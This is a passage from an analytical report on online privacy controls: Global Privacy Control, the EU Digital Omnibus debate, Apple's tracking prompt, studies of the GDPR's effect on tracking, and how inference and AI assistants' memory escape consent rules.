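Rasaii and colleagues studied cookies that trackers read before a visitor has answered the banner. Switching on GPC reduced these cookies by 30% on average. This is a modest effect for a signal meant to stop other firms' tracking, though some of the sites had no legal duty to obey it.

Regulators have begun to impose penalties. In 2022 California's attorney general reached a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly because it had ignored the signal. A $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline followed in 2025. The attorney general alleged that Healthline kept sharing readers' data with advertising firms after they had opted out, including the titles of articles that suggested a diagnosis. In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint search for sites that ignored GPC, according to Brann & Isaacson's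 *States Announce “Sweep” for Global Privacy Control Compliance* (2025). Past searches of this kind produced dozens or hundreds of warning letters and often led to penalties, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's client note *Joint state action raises stakes for Global Privacy Control compliance*.

The signal also depends on requests leaving from the user's browser. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI assistant to book a trip. The assistant reads the user's calendar and passes their name and dates to a travel company's software, which passes them to a hotel's. The user deals only with the assistant, and the common protocols that connect these programs do not pass on a refusal. Of the 29 AI products to which an opt-out from selling or sharing data for advertising applied, 14 had a documented one.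 Kochar and colleagues read the companies' documentation but did not test whether the controls worked.

### The European proposal

No European law specifies how sites must respond to GPC. The GDPR lets people object "by automated means using technical specifications" to the use of their data, but it does not name any specifications, so a site may treat the signal as a refusal or show its banner anyway. If Ines sent the signal and then clicked "accept all", lawyers could argue over which was her real choice.

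In November 2025 the Commission proposed to settle this in the Digital Omnibus, which would add two articles to the GDPR.

| Provision | What it would require or allow |
|---|---|
| Article 88a, exemptions | Sites could measure their own audience in aggregate and protect security without asking for consent |
| Article 88a, refusals | Users could refuse with a single click, and a site could not ask again for the same purpose for six months |
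| Article 88b, websites | After 24 months, sites would have to accept consent, refusal and objection sent automatically |
| Article 88b, browsers | Makers would have up to 48 months to let users send these choices |
| Article 88b, exception | Media companies would not have to obey the signal |

Sites would have to obey the signal up to two years before browser makers had to offer it. If the law took effect at the end of 2027, some people might wait until the end of 2031 for the setting.

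EDRi supports binding signals but opposes placing them in the GDPR. Its paper *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* (2026) argues that the ePrivacy Directive protects the device itself, whether or not the information on it is personal, while the GDPR protects personal data. The proposal would remove an individual's device from Article 5(3) of the directive whenever the information "constitutes or leads to" the processing of personal data. If a script on the cookery site reads Ines's screen size and fonts, these identify nobody until a firm combines them with other details, so the site may not know which law applies when it reads them.

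EDRi also fears that the new rules would be weaker, because Article 88a would let EU and national laws permit access without consent for a long list of public purposes. A company might then prefer to classify what it reads as personal data so that it falls under the looser rules. Moving the cookie rules into the GDPR would probably also bring them under its one-stop shop, so Ireland's regulator rather than CNIL would lead cookie cases against Google unless lawmakers provided otherwise.

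The member states objected more to the signal itself than to where it appeared in the law. On 18 June 2026 the Council, which represents their governments, circulated a text that removed Article 88b. Germany, France and Poland had asked for this, according to noyb. In *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Dachwitz (2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying and calls the signal the only proposal in the package meant to make life easier for users as well as companies.

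The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position is meant to reduce the number of banners by exempting more cookies from consent. White lists the exempt cookies in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* as those needed to provide a service, measure an audience or secure a device, and does not mention a signal. White describes the exemptions as changes to the ePrivacy Directive, which would meet part of EDRi's objection. None of them covers advertising, so the longest banners would remain.

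Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, and their two lead negotiators disagree about its purpose. The social democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while the centre-right Aura Salla wants deregulation. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments, and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that Parliament's position was due in February 2027. Only then can negotiations with the Council begin. The signal could return if Parliament supports it, but Parliament would have to persuade the governments that deliberately removed it.

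### The case for and against a European signal

noyb (2026) leads a coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics that wants Article 88b back. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, compares the signal to the language preference that browsers already send. On this view the technology is simple and California has shown that it can work, so the remaining obstacle is political. Supporters can also point to the American banner experiment, whose model valued a single browser setting well above any banner. The coalition wants signals to bind each company separately for each purpose, according to Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*. Ines could then allow her newspaper to use her data and refuse everyone else.

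The authorities that would enforce the rule also support the idea. EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's two data protection bodies, strongly support a legal solution to consent fatigue and think automated choices could simplify compliance. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) told the governments that Article 88b was one of the few parts of the package that simplified anything for consumers.

Lewiatan (2026), a Polish employers' confederation, and other business chambers make the opponents' best argument, which is that consent must be specific and informed to be legally valid. Ines can refuse in advance on sites she has never visited, because refusing requires no knowledge of them, but she cannot give informed consent to firms she has never heard of. A browser setting could therefore send a valid "no" to every site but hardly a valid "yes". Zimmeck and colleagues, who favour the signal and include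 GPC's founder, reach the same conclusion about GPC.

How serious this is depends on what one thinks banners are for. Under the GDPR, silence is not consent, so companies have no permission until someone agrees. A signal that can only refuse therefore takes away only their opportunity to ask, which is valuable because most people in the American experiment accepted when asked. noyb replies that people could still agree site by site, and accuses Google of treating the signal as a "kill switch" for all advertising. noyb is right about the text of the proposal, but the experiment showed that extra steps easily put people off. Many who would have accepted a newspaper's request might never open a menu to make an exception for it. Campaigners use this evidence against hidden refuse buttons, but it also supports the industry's forecast of lower revenue.

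A more detailed signal could answer the legal objection. EDRi suggests that a site should first declare its purposes and partners in a form that software can read, and that the browser should then reply with the user's choices. Researchers have developed a signal of this type for EU law, Advanced Data Protection Control, which IT:U, an Austrian university, describes as a way to reduce the number of banners people must answer. However, an unusual combination of answers could help trackers recognise a person, whereas GPC adds only one yes-or-no fact about them. Complexity was also one reason P3P failed. In that system, from the early 2000s, websites described their data practices in code and browsers compared them with the user's settings, but few sites adopted it.

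Associations of publishers and broadcasters call both articles "disproportionate and unworkable" because they would make it harder to ask for consent, according to Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model in Digital Omnibus*. noyb answers that media companies would be exempt from the signal. The rules on single-click refusal and the six-month pause would still apply to them, however, and the exemption would keep banners on news sites.

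The opponents' other main worry is that the system would turn browser makers into new gatekeepers, because they would design the screen on which everyone chooses (Euronews, 2026). EDRi shares this concern and proposes requiring browsers and operating systems to accept signals from independent privacy tools. Google lobbied against Article 88b even though it makes Chrome, perhaps because it expects to lose more as an advertising company than it would gain as a gatekeeper.

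### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple has exercised this kind of power on phones since April 2021 through App Tracking Transparency. Before an iPhone app may combine what a person does in it with data from other companies' apps or sites, it must show Apple's prompt, which offers "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". If the person refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a number that lets different apps recognise the same device. Another setting refuses for every app, so that none can ask. Zimmeck and colleagues note that the system rests on contracts between developers and Apple. Apple can remove an app that breaks the rules from the App Store, which gives companies a stronger reason to comply than most privacy laws do.

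Only 44% of users agreed in 2024, whereas before the change apps could read the identifier unless the user had found the setting that restricted it. Meta estimated in early 2022 that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Other forms of tracking continued. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change and found about as many tracking components in the newer versions. A few apps had begun to build a substitute identifier from the phone's characteristics, which Apple forbids. The prompt was much more effective against tracking that Apple controlled technically than against tracking it could only prohibit by contract.

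Competition authorities objected to the way Apple applied the system. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of protecting users but found the design neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not satisfy European consent law, so app publishers also had to show a request of their own. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice but needed to refuse it only once. This hurt small publishers most, because they rely on data from other companies. The Italian authority fined Apple about €98.6 million in December 2025 on similar grounds. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, had already fined Apple €8 million in December 2022 for personalising advertisements in its App Store without valid consent.

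The French and Italian rulings support the worry about gatekeepers. Apple wrote the question, decided what counts as tracking and chose a definition that left data from its own services largely untouched. It can also withdraw the system, and in October 2025 it warned that it might have to do so in Europe. The rulings do not show that a legal signal would have the same faults, since a legislature could set one wording for everyone and make browser makers obey it too. Apple's case is a good argument for EDRi's main demand, that the law should define what the signal means instead of leaving this to later technical standards.

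### Fewer occasions to notice

An opt-out signal sends Ines's choice to the site but gives her no information in return. If it removed the cookery site's banner, she would no longer see the list of purposes or the number of firms that wanted her data. Since 2023, California has let sites that honour opt-out signals drop their "Do Not Sell" link, which reminded every visitor that the site sold data. Charatan and Birrell (2023) examined this and other changes in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, a year-long study of 25,000 sites, and warned that dropping the link could weaken the right to opt out. Hausladen and colleagues cite a finding that nearly a quarter of popular sites that had offered the link later supported no opt-out at all, through either a link or a signal.

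People in Europe would lose less than it might seem, because many banners leave their purposes off the first screen and very few people read further. If sites obeyed the signal, there would also be less to notice, because other firms would stop adding to Ines's profile. Her visits to a site would still shape what that site showed her. In California this can happen without any prompt, but in the EU the site would still need consent for cookies used for its own personalisation. Some banners would therefore remain there, though they could be much shorter. Ines would learn more from a banner that only requested permission for the cookery site to use her reading history to choose recipes than from one that mixed this request with those of 200 advertisers.

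Since January 2026, California has required sites to confirm that they have honoured the signal. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, found that many do so in confusing ways and asked whether this was intentional. Some messages are clear. The technology site Ars Technica displays "Global Privacy Control Applied", and Facebook's message also said which use of data had changed and where to reverse the change. Facebook's message is more useful because it told people that the company had been using their activity on other companies' sites to choose their advertisements.

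A message on every site would bring back some of the interruptions that the signal is supposed to remove. The browser could instead keep a record that people can check when they want. If sites had to declare their purposes and partners to the browser, as EDRi proposes, the record could show Ines which firms had asked for her data that month and how the browser had responded. The iPhone's tracking settings already include a simple version of this, a list of the apps that have asked for permission with the user's answer beside each one.

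## How companies adapted, and what consent does not reach

Privacy law can protect people who never use a privacy control if it makes companies collect less data about everyone. The GDPR allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, so websites had a reason to cut back before it began to apply on 25 May 2018, regardless of what their visitors chose.

### Fewer tracking firms, for a while

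In the best-known study of this change, *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly opened more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like French visitors. They recorded which outside firms each page contacted, for example to fill advertising space, count visitors or play a video. A week after the deadline, sites contacted 15% fewer of these firms. Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so another cause seems unlikely. The drop was largest for advertising firms, at 24%.

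By the end of 2018 the total had returned to its old level, although sites still used 6% fewer advertising firms. Websites had been adding outside firms for over a decade and might otherwise have used still more of them, so the law may still have had an effect. Weak enforcement probably contributed to the return, since European regulators did not issue large fines to this industry until the end of 2020. In *Balancing act* (2023), a policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Goldberg reports that sites in countries with a reputation for lenient regulators were more likely to add firms back, and did so sooner.

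Websites tended to keep the large firms and drop the small ones. A standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, rose by 17% within a week. The index is 5,000 for two firms with half the market each and 10,000 for a monopoly. Google's share went from 28.8% to 31.9% and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%, according to SIEPR. Concentration did not depend on whether a site asked for consent, so the websites' own choices of supplier must have caused the increase.

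Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed over 110,000 websites for a longer period and found smaller changes. Right after the deadline, European sites with a European audience contacted 7.6% fewer outside domains, and 10.4% fewer that set cookies. Google's share rose by only 0.3 percentage points overall, from 29.7%, but by 1.4 points in visitor statistics. The difference is probably mainly because the data came from servers in California, and so showed how sites treated American visitors. The figures measure how far the GDPR's effects spread beyond the people it protects. Even non-European sites with no European audience, which the law does not cover, contacted 2.2% fewer domains.

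Peukert and colleagues suggest two reasons why Google did well. A website shares legal responsibility with the firms whose code it uses, so a large supplier with many lawyers looks safer than a small one. Moving data within one company has also become less risky than passing it to another.

Both studies stop in late 2018. *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026) compared 294 publishers, some subject to the GDPR and others not, from May 2017 to December 2019. The number of trackers rose in both groups, but more slowly where the GDPR applied. HEC Paris' *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* puts the effect at a fifth fewer trackers per site on average, with the largest decline among the most invasive ones.

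### Lost customers or lost records

A company that respects refusals of consent can no longer count the people who refuse, so its statistics can show a fall in visitors even if nobody has stopped visiting. Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, lists this among the main obstacles to studying the GDPR.

*Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) examined 1,084 companies that measured their traffic with Adobe software. After the GDPR's enforcement deadline, recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by 12%. The fall could reflect lost business or missing records of users who refused consent. The visitors who were still recorded viewed more pages and spent more per visit, which suggests that those who refused had been less valuable customers. Using this pattern, the economists estimate that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users withheld consent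 and that real revenue fell by at least 0.4%.

A simplified calculation, which treats people who refuse consent as average customers, shows how wide that range is. If 11.7% of users refuse and real revenue falls by 0.4%, recorded revenue falls by 12% (0.883 × 0.996 = 0.88). If only 0.6% refuse, real revenue must fall by about 11.5% to produce the same 12% fall. The recorded fall could therefore come almost entirely from unrecorded purchases or almost entirely from lost sales. Some sales do seem to have been lost, because visits that began with a display advertisement or a marketing e-mail fell most, and both depend on personal data.

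*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses data from an advertising firm that works for many travel websites. The firm recognises visitors by a cookie, predicts whether each will buy from the site she is on, and shows advertisements for rival travel agencies to those it expects to leave. Anyone who refuses cookies disappears from its data. The paper compares travel sites in five European countries with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia, where people travel at similar times of year, from April to July 2018. The GDPR reduced the number of cookies the firm saw by 12.5% and the number of searches by 10.7%. Some sites had not yet complied, so refusals were probably more common on those that had.

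The people who remained were easier to track. Before the GDPR, about 6 of every 100 cookies that the firm saw in one week appeared again four weeks later. The law raised that share by about 8%, to roughly 6.5 in 100.

One explanation is that some people had been deleting or blocking cookies to protect their privacy. The firm gave them a new cookie on each visit, so one person looked like several people who never came back. Once these people could refuse cookies, the false visitors disappeared from the data. If none of the lost cookies, 12.5% of the total, would have returned, then 6 in every 87.5 of the remaining ones would, or about 6.8%. The actual figure was a little lower, so some of the people who refused must have been ordinary returning visitors. The other explanation is that regular customers trust a travel site and consent, while occasional ones refuse. The economists found signs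 of both.

Advertisers raised their bids for the remaining visitors, and the firm's revenue fell by too little to distinguish from chance. Its predictions of who would buy did not become noticeably worse. People who refused consent were removed from the firm's records, as the law intended, but this gave the firm a clearer view of everyone else.

### Europe and elsewhere in 2026

More recent studies open the same sites from different countries at the same time, which avoids guessing what would have happened without the GDPR. For *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) visited 743 popular websites from eight places, both without touching the banner and after accepting everything. The table shows the average number of advertising and tracking domains a page contacted in Chrome.

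| Visitor's location | Banner left alone | After "accept all" |
|---|---|---|
| France | 9.3 | 33.9 |
| Ohio | 48.5 | 56.2 |

Visitors in France who accept everything still encounter about 40% fewer tracking domains than those in Ohio. If 61% accept, as in the American banner experiment, and sites treat everyone else like a visitor who has not clicked, the average is about 24 domains in France and 53 in Ohio. On these assumptions, European law would halve exposure to tracking even if most people accepted tracking. Prasad and colleagues also found that the choice of browser made less difference in France. The privacy-focused browser Brave contacted 31% fewer tracking domains than Chrome in Ohio, but only 13% fewer in France.

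*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) found a similar gap on 525 globally popular sites, which made 50.5% fewer tracker connections when opened from Germany and Spain than from eight countries outside the EU. Australia and California, where companies may track people until they object, had the most tracking. Brazil, India and several other countries in the study require prior consent, as the EU does, but rarely or never penalise companies for tracking without it. Only 28% of the sites showed a banner in all ten countries. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law now mostly protects people in the EU, although Peukert and colleagues had found some effect abroad in 2018.

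These differences are large, but they concern the number of firms that receive data. Tracy Miller concludes in *How Privacy Policies Shape the Future of the Online Economy* that privacy regulation in the EU and the United States has so far not fundamentally changed the business of funding websites with personal data.

### Tracking that a browser cannot see

Both 2026 studies count the connections a browser makes. Yu and colleagues write that the absence of a connection guarantees that no data was shared, but this is true only of data that travels through the browser. Zimmeck, one of Yu's co-authors, had already pointed out in the paper on GPC that a site can report visits from its own server.

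Suppose Ines buys a cookbook from the cookery site and enters her e-mail address. Her browser sends the order only to the site. The site's server then sends Meta a scrambled version of the address, along with the book's title and price. Meta scrambles its own users' addresses the same way, finds the one that matches, and adds the purchase to its data on Ines. A crawler visiting the site would record no trackers on the page.

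The site still needs Ines's consent if its server sends her personal data to Meta for personalised advertising, but violations are harder to detect. Anyone with a crawler can catch a site that sets an advertising cookie after a refusal, while only a whistleblower or a regulator with access to the company's systems can catch a server that forwards the same information.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common this is. Prasad and colleagues note that tracking firms increasingly work through the website itself. *An Empirical Inquiry into Surveillance Capitalism* (2025) examined years of records of trackers belonging to the largest American technology companies. From May 2024, the amount of data these trackers visibly transferred fell towards zero. The paper calls it improbable that all the companies decided to save bandwidth at once, and suggests a more fundamental change in how tracking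 works. A move to servers could explain the drop, but the companies had no obvious reason to make that move in the same month, so a change in how the database recorded traffic is at least as likely. The paper also found no clear link between a company's visible reach and its advertising revenue, which is another reason not to treat a count of trackers as a measure of how much companies know.

### What one company knows by itself

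Refusing trackers does not affect the data Ines gives directly to a service, such as her activity on her social network while she is logged in. The company may not need her consent for every use of that data because, as Johnson points out, companies can often rely on a contract or legitimate interest instead.

The Court of Justice has limited this for advertising, holding that users cannot reasonably expect a social network to use their data for personalised advertisements without their consent. Using data to rank posts is more open to argument, because a platform can say that a personalised feed is the service people signed up for. Mousavi and colleagues, who compared the data platforms hold on paying and non-paying users, warn that legitimate interest could justify almost any collection if nobody clearly separates data for advertisements from data for personalised content.

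Companies with many services and many logged-in users thus have the least to lose when people refuse consent elsewhere, but they do lose something when their own services are kept separate. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts in April 2026 that WhatsApp advertisements would be less well targeted for people who had not linked their account to Meta's other services, because the company has "limited information on WhatsApp". The DMA's consent rule protects that separation in the EU.

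Even if Ines has no account and refuses every consent request, the cookery site's server still receives her page requests and her network address, which shows roughly where she is. If she opens two recipes for gluten-free bread, the site could put a third at the top of the next page and keep no data after she leaves. To connect the pages of her visit, it would probably use a session cookie, which the browser deletes when the session ends. Such a cookie needs no consent if it is strictly necessary for the service.

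It is unclear whether recommendations based on the last five minutes meet that test. The rapporteur in the Fnac case distinguished suggestions that match the current search from suggestions based on past purchases, and these recommendations fall between the two. Meta's less personalised advertisements also rely partly on what a person is currently viewing.

This kind of personalisation is fairly easy to notice because it responds to what the user did minutes earlier. But if Ines refuses everything to see what the site looks like without her data, the test won't work, because the site will have begun adapting to her by the third page.

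### What other people's data reveals

A company can also learn about Ines from people who agreed to tracking. In an invented example, a newspaper has 1,000 readers, and 10% of them are expecting a child. An article about sleeping positions attracts 60% of the expectant readers and 5% of the others.

| | Open the article | Do not open it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting a child | 60 | 40 | 100 |
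| Not expecting | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Before a reader clicks anything, the estimated probability that she is pregnant is 10%. Of the 105 people who open the article, 60 are pregnant, so opening it raises the estimate to 60/105, or about 57%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If a second article attracts the two groups at the same rates, and opening one article does not otherwise make people more likely to open the other, 36 of the 60 pregnant readers and about 2 of the other 45 will open both, which raises the estimate to about 94%. In practice, the second click would raise the estimate by less, because someone who reads one article for her pregnant sister may well read the other too.

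The newspaper needs the 60% and the 5% to make this estimate. It can learn both from readers who consented to tracking, some of whom then bought a pram or entered a due date in a partner's app. If the paper had 100,000 readers and nine in ten refused, it would still have data on 10,000, of whom about 1,000 would be expecting. That is enough to estimate the 60% to within about three percentage points, provided that consenting and refusing readers have similar reading habits. From a reader who refuses, the paper then needs only her click, which it receives because it has to send her the article.

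The GDPR does apply to the result, because an estimate about an identifiable person is personal data. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that information from which someone can deduce a sensitive characteristic deserves the same special protection as a direct statement of it. In principle, then, the newspaper would need explicit consent to treat a reader as pregnant. But its software doesn't need to label her as pregnant. It may only have learned that people who open this article often click on advertisements for prams, and it can make the calculation in a fraction of a second and discard it. If she then requested a copy of her data, there would be no record of the calculation to give her. She would see an advertisement for a pram, perhaps with the accurate explanation that it relates to the page she is reading.

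*Too Much Data*, by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, models how this lowers the price at which people sell their data. Suppose Ines and her sister would each accept €10 for the loss of all their privacy, and are so alike that either sister's data reveals 80% of what a company wants to know about the other. Once her sister has sold, Ines has lost €8 worth of privacy without being asked. Her own data would reveal only the remaining 20%, so she will sell for €2. Her sister, expecting Ines to sell, reasons the same way. The company pays €4 in total for a loss that the sisters value at €20. It would still buy if the data were worth only €12 to it, which would leave the three of them €8 worse off in total than if nobody had sold.

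The numbers are again invented, but as in the model, other people's sharing lowers the price of a person's own data. Aridor and colleagues cite the model among several theories that predict too much data collection for this reason. They contrast the theory, in which people who share expose those who do not, with their own finding that people who refused at the travel sites made those who shared easier to track.

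Consent rates on banners may also be high partly because one more refusal would hide very little. Better banners cannot solve this problem, because each reader can decide only about her own data. Rules that limit the use of an inference, such as the DSA's ban on targeting advertisements by profiling with sensitive data, apply whatever readers choose. But they depend on auditors who can detect such inferences, and the first audits of the large platforms did not look for them.

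### Assistants that remember

AI assistants need to infer much less because people tell them things directly. If Ines asks one to plan a week of dinners, she may mention that her doctor suspects coeliac disease, and many assistants will remember this the next time she asks about food. Using that memory to improve the answers is a form of personalisation, but no cookie banner covers it because the data comes from the conversation.

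In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from a short list of saved notes to all of a user's past conversations. Users could read and delete the notes, which gave them a clearer view of their profile than most companies give. They could also stop ChatGPT from using past conversations, but they had no similar list of what it drew from them. The wider memory was not available in the EU at first.

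Some companies also use conversations with an AI assistant in their other products. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's exchanges with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It notified users beforehand but offered no separate way to refuse, so anyone who objected had to stop using the assistant. Meta said that it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to select advertisements. This exclusion may be hard to apply, because a request for gluten-free recipes could be about health or just about cooking. The change did not at first apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

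This disclosure tells people that Meta collects the data and that the data affects what they see. It does not connect a particular post to a particular conversation, so a user who sees more baking videos cannot tell whether they result from a question she asked last week or from the videos she has watched since.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. It said that advertisers would not see people's conversations and that users could turn off personalised advertising. This choice is easier to find than on many older services, but advertisements in the middle of advice raise a new difficulty. Although readers can usually tell an article from the advertisement beside it, someone who receives a tailored recommendation from an assistant needs to know which parts are paid for and which parts of her history shaped the rest.

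Data may soon also flow from feeds to assistants. Li told analysts in April 2026 that Meta wanted an assistant able to "understand your context and preferences based on your likes and interests", and named personalisation as one of two main features of the company's future AI products. One analyst remarked that Meta had designed its new model to draw on everything people do across its apps, but that the model did not yet do so. The assistant's shopping mode was available only in the United States. Li's answer on personalisation covered how useful it would be, but not what users would be told.

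In the EU, the DMA would probably require Meta to get consent before combining conversations with data from Facebook or Instagram. A non-profiled feed under the DSA could not use the conversations. Neither rule governs how an assistant uses its own memory of Ines to answer her. She can ask it what it remembers, but the reply is generated text, which may leave things out or get them wrong. She would have to send an access request to see what the company has stored.
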